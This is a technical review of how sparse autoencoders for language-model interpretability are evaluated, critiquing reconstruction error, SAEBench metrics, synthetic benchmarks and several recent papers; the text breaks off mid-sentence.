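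Minimising message length can lead to different features than minimising L0. Suppose two features each fire on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE could use one latent for each feature, or three latents, with one for each feature alone and one for the pair. The reconstruction is the same, but the three-latent version lowers the features' contribution to L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. If the sender uses the most efficient code for each latent's firing pattern, the two-latent version takes 0.938 bits per token and the three-latent version takes 0.954. Minimising L0 therefore combines the features, even though keeping them separate gives a shorter message. If the features fired together on 8% of tokens, the three-latent version would take only 0.685 bits per token, so it would have both the lower L0 and the shorter message.

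Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and L0s to the same error. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the data, while narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest message lay between these extremes and learned strokes that could form part of several digits.

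Whether this method would find a useful optimum for language models is less clear. By the GPT-4 formula, 32 active latents at a width of 196,608 give about the same error as 39.5 at a width of 131,072. With 7 bits per value, the wider SAE needs about 787 bits per token and the narrower one about 948. An SAE much wider and sparser than either might therefore give the shortest message, although a larger decoder also takes more bits to describe. The method also cannot choose an L0 at a fixed width, as *Sparse but Wrong* points out, because SAEs of the same width with different L0s usually have different errors.

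### Comparisons at an L0 of 20 to 100

Many published comparisons use L0s well below 200, such as the 16, 32 and 64 in the BatchTopK experiments on Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the listed L0s of open SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, and found that most were below 100. If their estimate of the correct L0 for Gemma 2 2B is roughly right, SAEs for that model with L0s this low probably mix features to some extent. The correct L0 may be different for GPT-2 small and other models, where nobody has measured it with this method.

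Claims about reconstruction still require matched L0. If two variants are properly trained and one has 5% less error at an L0 of 32, it reconstructs better at that sparsity, but part of the difference could come from mixing correlated features more effectively. The toy models do not show that the variant with lower error always mixes more, so lower error is not evidence of worse features either. Two variants might mix features equally and differ for another reason, such as the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

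Plotting $c_{\text{dec}}$ for both SAEs at the same width and L0 would help to separate these explanations. If the SAE with the lower error also had a clearly higher $c_{\text{dec}}$, that would suggest that mixing contributed to its lead. Extending the comparison past the elbow, to an L0 of perhaps 300 on Gemma-2-2b, would show whether the lead persists where the SAEs are less likely to mix features. Researchers may still prefer an L0 of 50 in practice, because a person can inspect 50 active latents on a token more easily than 200, but each latent may then represent a less distinct concept.

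## Do tests of feature quality agree with the reconstruction ranking?

An SAE that mixes correlated features can have lower reconstruction error at a low L0 than one with the correct dictionary, so researchers who claim that a variant learns better features need other evidence. On language models, where nobody knows the true features, they use indirect tests, such as whether a latent tracks a labelled concept. On synthetic data, they can compare the latents with the true features. Both approaches often rank the variants differently than reconstruction error does. But the indirect tests are noisy, and SAEs with partly random weights do well on some of them.

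### The main tests in SAEBench

SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, runs eight evaluations on the same SAE. Of the evaluations that measure more than reconstruction, four come up most often.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. The benchmark picks the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a logistic regression on those latents and reports its accuracy on new texts. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a later version, sae-probes, uses 113.

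**Automated interpretation** uses two language models. The first reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and predicts which other texts make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

The benchmark has a separate test for **absorption**, the fault in which a latent for "short" fires instead of the general "starts with S" latent. The test trains a classifier on the language model's activations to recognise a token's first letter, then finds tokens that the classifier gets right but the SAE's main first-letter latents miss. Such a token counts as absorbed if another latent supplies at least 40% of the first-letter direction in the activation.

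**RAVEL** tests whether latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, the benchmark copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", decodes the result and puts it back into the language model. Ideally, the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The *cause* score measures the intended change, the *isolation* score measures how well the edit preserves the other facts, and the *disentanglement* score is the average of the two.

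Two more scores rely on removing latents. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. It measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents most closely linked to gender. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents linked to one class, such as one profession, and measures how much more this harms the classifier for that class than those for other classes.

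Some of these tests, including sparse probing and automated interpretation, can't detect a bad decoder because they depend only on when latents fire. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE from Gemma Scope, so that each latent fired on the same tokens as before but added the wrong direction. The score for sparse probing with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretation stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

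### Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench

For the March 2025 release, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE variants at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, with L0s from about 20 to 640. RAVEL scores generally rose with L0, as reconstruction does. But at L0s between 20 and 200, the variants that scored best were not the ones that reconstructed best. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, reconstructed slightly worse than the others but led on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP, and came close to the lead on sparse probing. The announcement reports wins on five of the eight metrics, although it names only four clear wins. The advantage was largest at a width of 65,000 and may shrink or vanish in smaller SAEs.

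Absorption can lower L0 without increasing reconstruction error, which explains the absorption result and some of the worse reconstruction. Suppose "starts with S" is active on 10% of tokens and "short" on 2%, always together with "starts with S". The two features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. If each has its own latent, the two latents add 0.12 to L0. If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent need not activate on those tokens, and the two add only 0.10. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so at a matched L0 the absorbing SAE can use an average of 0.02 more active latents per token to reduce error elsewhere.

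In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary might contain the general latent but not the one for "short". If the general latent fires on "short", this dictionary leaves one feature out of its reconstruction and has a squared error of 1. If the latent doesn't fire, the dictionary leaves out both features and has an error of 2. Training therefore favors keeping the general latent active, which takes up part of the L0 that another variant would use for reconstruction.

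Variants designed mainly to reconstruct better, such as Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, were often hard to tell apart on the feature tests. Their reconstruction improved without a comparable improvement in measured feature quality. The features may not have improved, or the tests may have been too noisy to detect the improvement.

### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench is a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Its standard data has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and a true L0 of 34. The most common features are set to fire on 40% of samples. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child in a tree can fire only when its parent does, and at most one of a parent's four children can fire at once. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, so there aren't enough for every feature to have its own.

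The benchmark measures feature recovery in two ways. The first, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), concerns the decoder. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the $n$ latents:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} |\cos(d_j,\, g_{\pi(j)})|,$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction and $g_{\pi(j)}$ is the direction of its partner. The second measure treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. *Precision* is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, *recall* is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and

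$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which had the lowest reconstruction error, did poorly on both measures. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly, so at the extremes the ranking by reconstruction error was almost the reverse of the ranking by feature recovery. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell in between on both reconstruction and feature recovery and were nearly tied, especially at L0s of 20 and 25. Logistic regressions trained on the activations with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so a linear detector could recover these features from the activations better than any of the SAEs did.

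To find out why Matching Pursuit did so poorly on features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. For random directions, the largest cosine between a feature and any other is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N / D}$, where $N$ is the number of features and $D$ the number of dimensions. This gives about 0.11 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.28 in 256. As the overlap grew, the other variants explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its MCC and F1 fell. This is probably because it picks latents one at a time. When features overlap heavily, some latent usually points roughly along whatever the earlier latents left unexplained, and adding it lowers the error even if its feature isn't present.

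The broad pattern also held when the researchers changed the features' correlations, firing rates and hierarchy. Stronger correlations raised the explained variance of every variant except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if SAEs reconstruct better by mixing correlated features. The one notable exception to the usual ranking was that plain L1 SAEs had the best MCC when the strength of each feature varied widely from sample to sample. The researchers don't know why.

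Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. Suppose a feature is present in 100 samples. A latent in a sparse SAE fires on 70 samples, 68 of them correctly, and one in a denser SAE fires on 130, 90 of them correctly. The first latent has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.68, while the second has a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.90. Their F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Which latent is better depends on whether false alarms or misses matter more.

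False positives may do little harm to sparse probing scores, because the logistic regression can learn to ignore weak firings. Those scores may therefore peak at a higher L0 than F1 does. In a separate set of SAEs that Chanin trained on the same synthetic data, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose for every variant except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC held steady or rose slightly as L0 rose.

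### Equal error with very different recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a case in which reconstruction error did not reflect a large difference in recovery. They generated samples from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both the width and the L0 matched the data.

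In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three variants recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the second version, the most common features fired about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four variants explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common features.

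Missing a rare feature adds little reconstruction error, which explains part of this result. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the rarest 57% produce only 1.4%. But if TopK found roughly the most common 43% of features and the other SAEs found the most common 8%, the features that only TopK found would produce about 44% of all firings. The other SAEs must then have reconstructed those firings about as well as TopK did, but from the wrong directions.

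TopK's large lead over BatchTopK is surprising, since the two differ only in how they share active latents among samples. Korznikov and colleagues think a fixed number of latents per sample leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They don't report the training budget or the number of dead latents for these runs, so TopK may also lead because the other three variants were poorly trained.

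### Why the two synthetic studies disagree

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four variants on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by the average cosine between true features and their closest latents.

| Variant | Explained variance, L0 20 | Recovery, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 100 | Recovery, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
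| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They take this as confirmation that high explained variance can go with poor recovery, and the absolute scores do show that. But the table also supports using reconstruction to rank the variants. Explained variance and recovery give the same order at an L0 of 20, and at 100 they disagree only about JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which nearly tie. Matryoshka has the worst recovery here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it had the best on the same benchmark.

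The two groups compared different sets of variants. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained no plain TopK SAEs, so their results neither confirm nor contradict TopK's lead. The disagreement about Matryoshka probably has more to do with training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the SAEs for this data and gave Matryoshka its own auxiliary loss to prevent dead latents, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their other synthetic experiment. Korznikov and colleagues also used two L0s that were not close to the true value of 34, and one of them, 100, was far above it.

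The SAEs may also have had different widths. If each of 4,096 latents had to cover four of the 16,384 features, its best direction would point equally along all four, with a cosine of 0.5 to each if the features were perpendicular. Some overlap between the features could raise this a little, but not to the 0.825 that TopK reached at an L0 of 100. Either the SAEs were wider than the benchmark recommends or the average covered only some of the features, so it is unsafe to compare these results directly with the published MCC scores.

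In the 100-dimensional data, the features themselves are harder to detect. Suppose an SAE has the correct dictionary and scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the activation. If every active feature has strength 1, an active latent scores about 1, plus noise from the other features. In 100 dimensions, the noise from 20 active features has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45.$$

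About 1.3% of inactive latents, or roughly 40, would score above 1 by chance, which is twice the number of active features. On SynthSAEBench, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{34/768} \approx 0.21$, and fewer than one sample in 50 would have any inactive latent scoring that high. A trained encoder can do better than plain dot products, but in the crowded data even the correct dictionary would produce many false positives, so wrong directions can have comparable reconstruction error.

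The absence of a hierarchy also matters, because nested dictionaries help when broad features contain narrower ones, as in SynthSAEBench's trees. Independent features have no such structure. Many concepts in language form hierarchies, so SynthSAEBench is probably the more relevant test for Matryoshka SAEs. Neither study establishes how TopK would compare with a well-tuned Matryoshka SAE.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

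On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a null test. If a benchmark measures learned features, an SAE that couldn't learn some of its directions should score much worse than an ordinary one. They trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- A *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* can change, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
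- A *frozen encoder* keeps its random rows, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The frozen decoder uses random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations.

| SAE | Unexplained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
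|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.148 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.215 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.525 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract says that the restricted SAEs "match" trained ones, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 in RAVEL. The 0.69 comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder, which did best of the restricted SAEs in probing but poorly in RAVEL. The 0.73 comes from the one with a soft-frozen decoder, which did best in RAVEL but poorly in probing. In automated interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90.

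Still, a probing accuracy of 0.69 isn't evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions, because an SAE with random decoder directions can reach it. Among tens of thousands of latents, one can often track a concept reasonably well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running the restricted versions alongside a new SAE, which gives a floor for each score. If the floor is 0.69, scores of 0.72 and 0.71 for two variants are both close to it.

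How much more the null test shows is debatable, because none of these SAEs is entirely random. Sparse probing and automated interpretation use only the encoder, and the SAEs with frozen or soft-frozen decoders have trained encoders. These SAEs may score well because an encoder can learn useful detectors even when the decoder is poor.

The soft-frozen decoder can also change more than its name suggests. A unit-length direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with nearly any feature. Chance cosines in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream are about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature is practically zero, but a latent doesn't need to be that close to be useful. A stricter limit of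 0.95 still permits a perpendicular component of length 0.31. Under that limit, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the single-latent probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637.

Controls with more randomness gave lower scores. When Chanin randomized all of an SAE's weights and matched its L0 with a threshold, its score fell from 0.858 to 0.744 on five-latent probing, from 0.790 to 0.694 on automated interpretation, and from 0.697 to 0.291 on RAVEL. The gaps are large, though 0.744 is still high for an SAE with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained SAEs on a randomly initialized Pythia-1B. These generally scored much lower than SAEs trained on the real model, except on TPP.

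For single-latent probing, the trained SAE scores 0.029 higher than the frozen decoder, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.017. Three seeds are too few to distinguish a real gap of this size from zero, but that doesn't show that the two SAEs are equally good. Across three sites in two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 RAVEL comparisons.

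RAVEL scores also barely varied at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, where every BatchTopK SAE, trained or restricted, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which averages 0.5, so these scores provide little evidence about the features.

Reconstruction error separated the trained SAEs from the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons. In the table, the soft-frozen SAE leaves 45% more variance unexplained than the trained one, and the frozen decoder leaves nearly three times as much. The null test therefore casts more doubt on the feature tests than on reconstruction error. A large gap in error shows that something is badly wrong with an SAE, but the synthetic results show that low error doesn't guarantee correct features.

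### How large must a gap be?

Most comparisons are between two trained variants whose scores differ by a few hundredths or less. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six of SAEBench's tests that gives the smallest differences worth believing. He ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two SAEs with one run each must differ by at least

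$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s$$

for significance at the 5% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and the $t$ value of 2.78 allows for an estimate of $s$ from only five runs.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
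| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

If a new variant scores 0.74 on single-latent sparse probing and the baseline scores 0.72, the difference is well within the noise. The same difference on sae-probes would be five times the threshold, which is a good reason to use its larger set of datasets.

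RAVEL's overall score varies far less from run to run than the two scores it averages. The cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average is only 0.001. That is possible only if the two scores move in almost exactly opposite directions. In some runs, the edit probably changes more of the activation, which raises the cause score and lowers the isolation score by about as much. A lead on the cause score alone could therefore come from an edit that changes more of the activation.

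With $S$ runs per SAE, the threshold falls to $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. Chanin prints $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from the formula and would make small gaps look more reliable than they are. By the formula, detecting a difference of 0.01 in single-latent sparse probing takes about eight runs per SAE.

Repeating an evaluation on the same SAE reduces noise from the evaluation, but not the variation between training seeds, because each seed produces a different SAE. To measure that variation, Chanin trained 12 Matryoshka SAEs with the same width and $k$, using three seeds for each of four settings. The settings differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes training sampled at each step. He then split the variance of every score into parts due to the setting, the training seed, and changes between checkpoints. In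 single-latent sparse probing, the setting accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

Only seven of the 34 scores had a share above 20% for the setting, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. They were squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity, the share of live latents, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. The other 27 could not reliably separate the four settings. Researchers often have to choose between settings that differ no more than these four do.

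**SCR and TPP** had more serious problems. In a second set of four SAEs, TPP scores with 50 or more latents removed fell during training for all four, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data, TPP with 10 latents removed had a rank correlation of −0.03 with MCC. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with 10 removed, SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

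This weakens the case for Matryoshka on SAEBench, since two of its four clear wins were on SCR and TPP. The other two were on RAVEL and absorption. The audit did not cover absorption, which detects a specific fault rather than measuring overall quality. The evidence that Matryoshka learns better features now rests more heavily on RAVEL, absorption and SynthSAEBench.

### The most precise measure is not the most valid

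Reconstruction error was the least noisy measure in the audit. Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with $k$ set to 50 and 100, and divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error and much lower for every feature test, as the second column below shows. The third column gives the share of variance due to the setting in the 12 similar Matryoshka SAEs.

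| Measure | Spread relative to fluctuation | Share due to setting | Relation to known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 14.2 | 0.39 | Nearly reversed at the extremes in SynthSAEBench |
| sae-probes, one or five latents | 5.4–6.6 | 0.25–0.27 | Not tested in this form |
| Sparse probing, one to ten latents | 2.8–4.2 | 0.05–0.15 | Correlates with MCC |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 | 0.25 | Needs a real language model |
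| Automated interpretation | 1.8 | 0.16 | Needs real text |

The figure of 14.2 probably makes squared error look somewhat better than it should. Two of the four SAEs had twice the L0 of the others, and a higher L0 lowers the error regardless of feature quality. The 12 Matryoshka SAEs are a cleaner test because they all had a $k$ of 100. Squared error ranked their four settings in the same order for all three training seeds, so its advantage isn't due only to L0. The share of live latents separated the settings even better, with 78% of its variance due to the setting, so differences in that share may explain some of the differences in error.

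But even when the ranking by error is consistent, the SAE with the lowest error can be the wrong choice. In the same 12 runs, all three seeds gave the lowest squared error when training sampled one nested size per step, but the highest five-latent sae-probes score when it sampled two. Sampling more sizes puts more weight on the smaller dictionaries, which should raise the error of the full SAE, so this could be a small version of the trade-off between Matryoshka and other variants. The same setting would come out best in all three seeds by chance one time in 16, so the probing result needs more runs before anyone relies on it.

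The feature tests also disagree with one another when the SAEs are similar. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 among the four SAEs with different variants and L0s, but only 0.08, close to no agreement, among the similar Matryoshka SAEs. It would therefore be easy to pick a test that favours a new variant, so choosing the tests before training is a sensible precaution.

Sparse probing has the best direct evidence of validity. Across 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents, for concepts that involved features within the SAE's capacity. But with 16 latents and single-feature concepts, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so an easy version of the test can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Chanin also reports one correlation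 for all 35 SAEs together, although their L0s ranged from 15 to 45. Part of that correlation may come from L0, since MCC tends to rise slightly with L0 and a probe can ignore extra firings. The correlation is good evidence that probing detects large differences in feature recovery, but weaker evidence that it can pick the better of two variants at the same L0.

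## How do recent published comparisons hold up under these checks?

This section applies the checks to four papers published between August 2025 and October 2026. A paper can pass a check, fail it or leave out the information needed to apply it. Missing information is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the comparison is flawed.

### AdaptiveK

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, propose a TopK SAE that uses more latents on complex texts. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rate the complexity of 250,000 texts, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation of each text's last token. The SAE uses the predicted rating to set $k$ between 20 and 320. They compared this SAE with seven other variants on eight language models and claim that it reconstructs better than all seven at equal sparsity.

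They trained the baselines themselves, with the same width of 16,384 and on the same activations. But they used only one activation per text, which gives about 122 updates at 2,048 activations per batch. A comparison this early in training mostly shows which variant learns fastest. The shortest run in the data study by Ghosh and colleagues used 20 times as many activations, and its latents still had very little in common with those of a long run.

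The auxiliary loss, the usual remedy for dead latents, may not have worked either. If it used Gao and colleagues' window of 10 million tokens, no latent could have counted as dead in a run of 250,000 tokens, and the loss would have had no effect. Yao and colleagues report neither the window nor the number of dead latents.

They also don't explain how they aligned L0 when $k$ varies between texts. The natural choice is the average, which was 214 on Gemma 2 2B (range 96 to 291). The TopK baselines had $k$ set to 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, so none of them matches it. We can estimate how much this matters from AdaptiveK's own results. When Yao and colleagues raised the upper limit on $k$, the average rose from 214 to 415 and the unexplained variance fell from 0.257 to 0.211, or about 19% per doubling of the average. At that rate, the difference in the number of latents alone would give AdaptiveK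 about 8% less error than a TopK SAE at 160, and would give a TopK SAE at 320 about 11% less error than AdaptiveK.

Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK had lower error than TopK at every $k$. It even beat a TopK SAE with 640 latents per token while using a third as many, so an L0 mismatch can't explain that win. But to make up for having so few active latents, AdaptiveK would need about 28% less error than TopK at equal L0, which is suspiciously large. Poorly trained baselines are a more likely explanation. On Pythia-160M, the TopK SAE with $k = 640$ often fired fewer than 640 latents, which happens only when fewer than 640 latents have positive scores.

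There is also little sign that the adaptive $k$ caused the lead. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Yao and colleagues varied how strongly $k$ responds to complexity. With a weak response, $k$ ranged from 143 to 225 and averaged 188. With a strong one, it ranged from 58 to 315 and averaged 232. The higher average alone should have cut the error by about 6%, but the error fell by only 1.5%. A better test would be to shuffle the values of $k$ among the texts. If the error stayed the same, that would show that matching $k$ to complexity doesn't reduce it.

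The paper reports no repeated runs, and its figures for AdaptiveK are inconsistent. One table gives an explained variance of 0.743 on Gemma 2 2B. Another gives 0.80, which means 22% less error, for what appear to be the same settings and the same average $k$.

The best evidence for AdaptiveK is its score of 0.62 on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others. TopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same data scored well below that. AdaptiveK also had less feature absorption than the SAEs released with SAEBench, but those were trained on 2,000 times as many activations, and short training by itself lowers absorption. The results suggest that AdaptiveK does well when there is very little training data, but they don't show that it would beat other SAEs that had been trained adequately.

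### L1 and TopK on a toy model

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compares L1 and TopK SAEs on a toy model with known features. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, and each feature is present in 5% of samples. It drops the 10 least important features and represents the other 22. The SAEs have 128 latents. *Recovery precision* is the share of the 22 features whose direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with some latent's decoder direction. The table gives averages over three seeds.

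| Variant | L0 | Loss | Recovery precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10.69 | 0.00334 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| TopK, $k = 13$ | 12.92 | 0.00031 | 0.11 ± 0.06 |
| TopK, $k = 9$ | 8.99 | 0.00060 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| L1 | 4.42 | 0.01427 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.00 | 0.01064 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

In the first two rows, TopK has about a tenth of the L1 SAE's loss but half its recovery precision, and it uses 21% more latents. In the third row, TopK uses fewer latents than the L1 SAE and still has less than a fifth of its loss, with the same precision. Interpolating between the two TopK rows on logarithmic axes gives a loss of about 0.00044 at an L0 of 10.69. The L1 SAE's loss is 7.6 times that, compared with 10.8 times TopK's loss in the unmatched pair, so the L0 gap accounts for only part of TopK's lead in reconstruction. Interpolating precision gives about 0.17, and three seeds are too few to distinguish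 that from the L1 SAE's 0.23.

But these L0s are too high for the comparison to mean much. The activations have only 8 dimensions, so low error is easy to reach. The average sample contains only $22 \times 0.05 = 1.1$ of the represented features. The recovery scores are also close to chance. In 8 dimensions, a random direction has an absolute cosine above 0.9 with a given feature with probability 0.00094, so 128 random directions would recover a share of about

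$$1 - (1 - 0.00094)^{128} \approx 0.11.$$

The TopK SAE with $k = 13$ does no better than that.

The comparison at an L0 of about 4 is much stronger. TopK recovered all 22 features in every seed and had 25% less loss, even though the L1 SAE used slightly more latents. But the lower loss seems to come from shrinkage in the L1 SAE. Bal repeated Gao and colleagues' search for better activation values with the chosen latents fixed, which reduced the squared error by 91.2% for L1 and 64.8% for TopK. Applying those reductions to the losses in the table would leave about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, reversing the ranking. This may be because an L1 SAE can use more latents on samples that need them, while TopK always uses four. The percentages come from a single batch, so the reversal needs confirmation.

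A later run raises a more serious doubt about the figures at high L0. Bal retrained the SAEs with settings that make each run exactly repeatable, and the one with $k = 13$ recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82%. The original figure was 11%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Bal's explanation is that the new settings led training to different weights. A jump this large means that either the three seeds didn't capture a large source of variation or something else in the setup changed. Until someone finds the cause, the figures of 11% and 23% can't be used to rank the two variants.

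The main contribution of Bal's paper is a test of whether each matched latent fires when its feature is presented alone. In the retrained SAE with $k = 4$, 2 of the 22 latents failed this test, despite cosines above 0.999. The toy model represents some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. Matching by absolute cosine assigns that latent to both features, but the latent can fire for only one of them.

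The abstract says that up to 77% of features that pass the 0.90 threshold fail this test. That figure comes from the original SAE with $k = 13$, where 17 of all 22 matched pairs failed, but only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90. In the retrained SAE, 3 of the 18 recovered features failed.

### Fewer dead latents or lower error

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* proposes the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE). It gives each latent its own L1 penalty, weaker for latents with high average values, and adds a small penalty on the squared values. The paper compares AEN with TopK on Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents and three seeds, and on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and no repeated runs reported. Each cell gives TopK first and AEN second.

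| Model and target L0 | Measured L0 | Unexplained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 16 | 16.0 / 18.2 | 0.320 / 0.368 | 2.3% / 6.6% |
| Pythia, 32 | 32.0 / 33.9 | 0.240 / 0.281 | 13.9% / 1.3% |
| Pythia, 128 | 128.0 / 127.5 | 0.096 / 0.146 | 12.0% / 3.1% |
| Llama, 32 | 32.0 / 34.5 | 0.495 / 0.801 | 88.0% / 55.4% |
| Llama, 64 | 64.0 / 68.8 | 0.420 / 0.600 | 80.2% / 45.0% |
| Llama, 128 | 127.8 / 125.8 | 0.344 / 0.531 | 80.3% / 39.3% |

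TopK clearly reconstructs better than AEN. AEN leaves between 15% and 62% more variance unexplained, although it uses more latents in four of the six rows and at most 2% fewer in the others. Dead latents can't explain TopK's lead, because they put TopK at a disadvantage. On Llama at an L0 of 32, TopK had about 15,700 working latents and AEN had about 58,500.

AEN had fewer dead latents in five of the six rows, but the paper trained TopK without an auxiliary loss to keep compute equal and to see whether AEN could avoid dead latents without help. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AEN has fewer dead latents than TopK as people normally train it. The encoder and decoder also started from random weights, without the parallel initialization that Gao and colleagues found helpful. The paper varied only $k$ for TopK.

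A synthetic test in the same paper shows how much a missing remedy can matter. The feature directions there have cosines of about 0.9 with one another, and 16 features are active in each sample. TopK ended with 97.7% of its latents dead, compared with 40.9% for AEN, and AEN also had the lower error. The paper blames the overlap between directions. But such directions share a large common component, which gives the activations a large mean. The active features have an average strength of 2, so the ratio of the mean to the spread is

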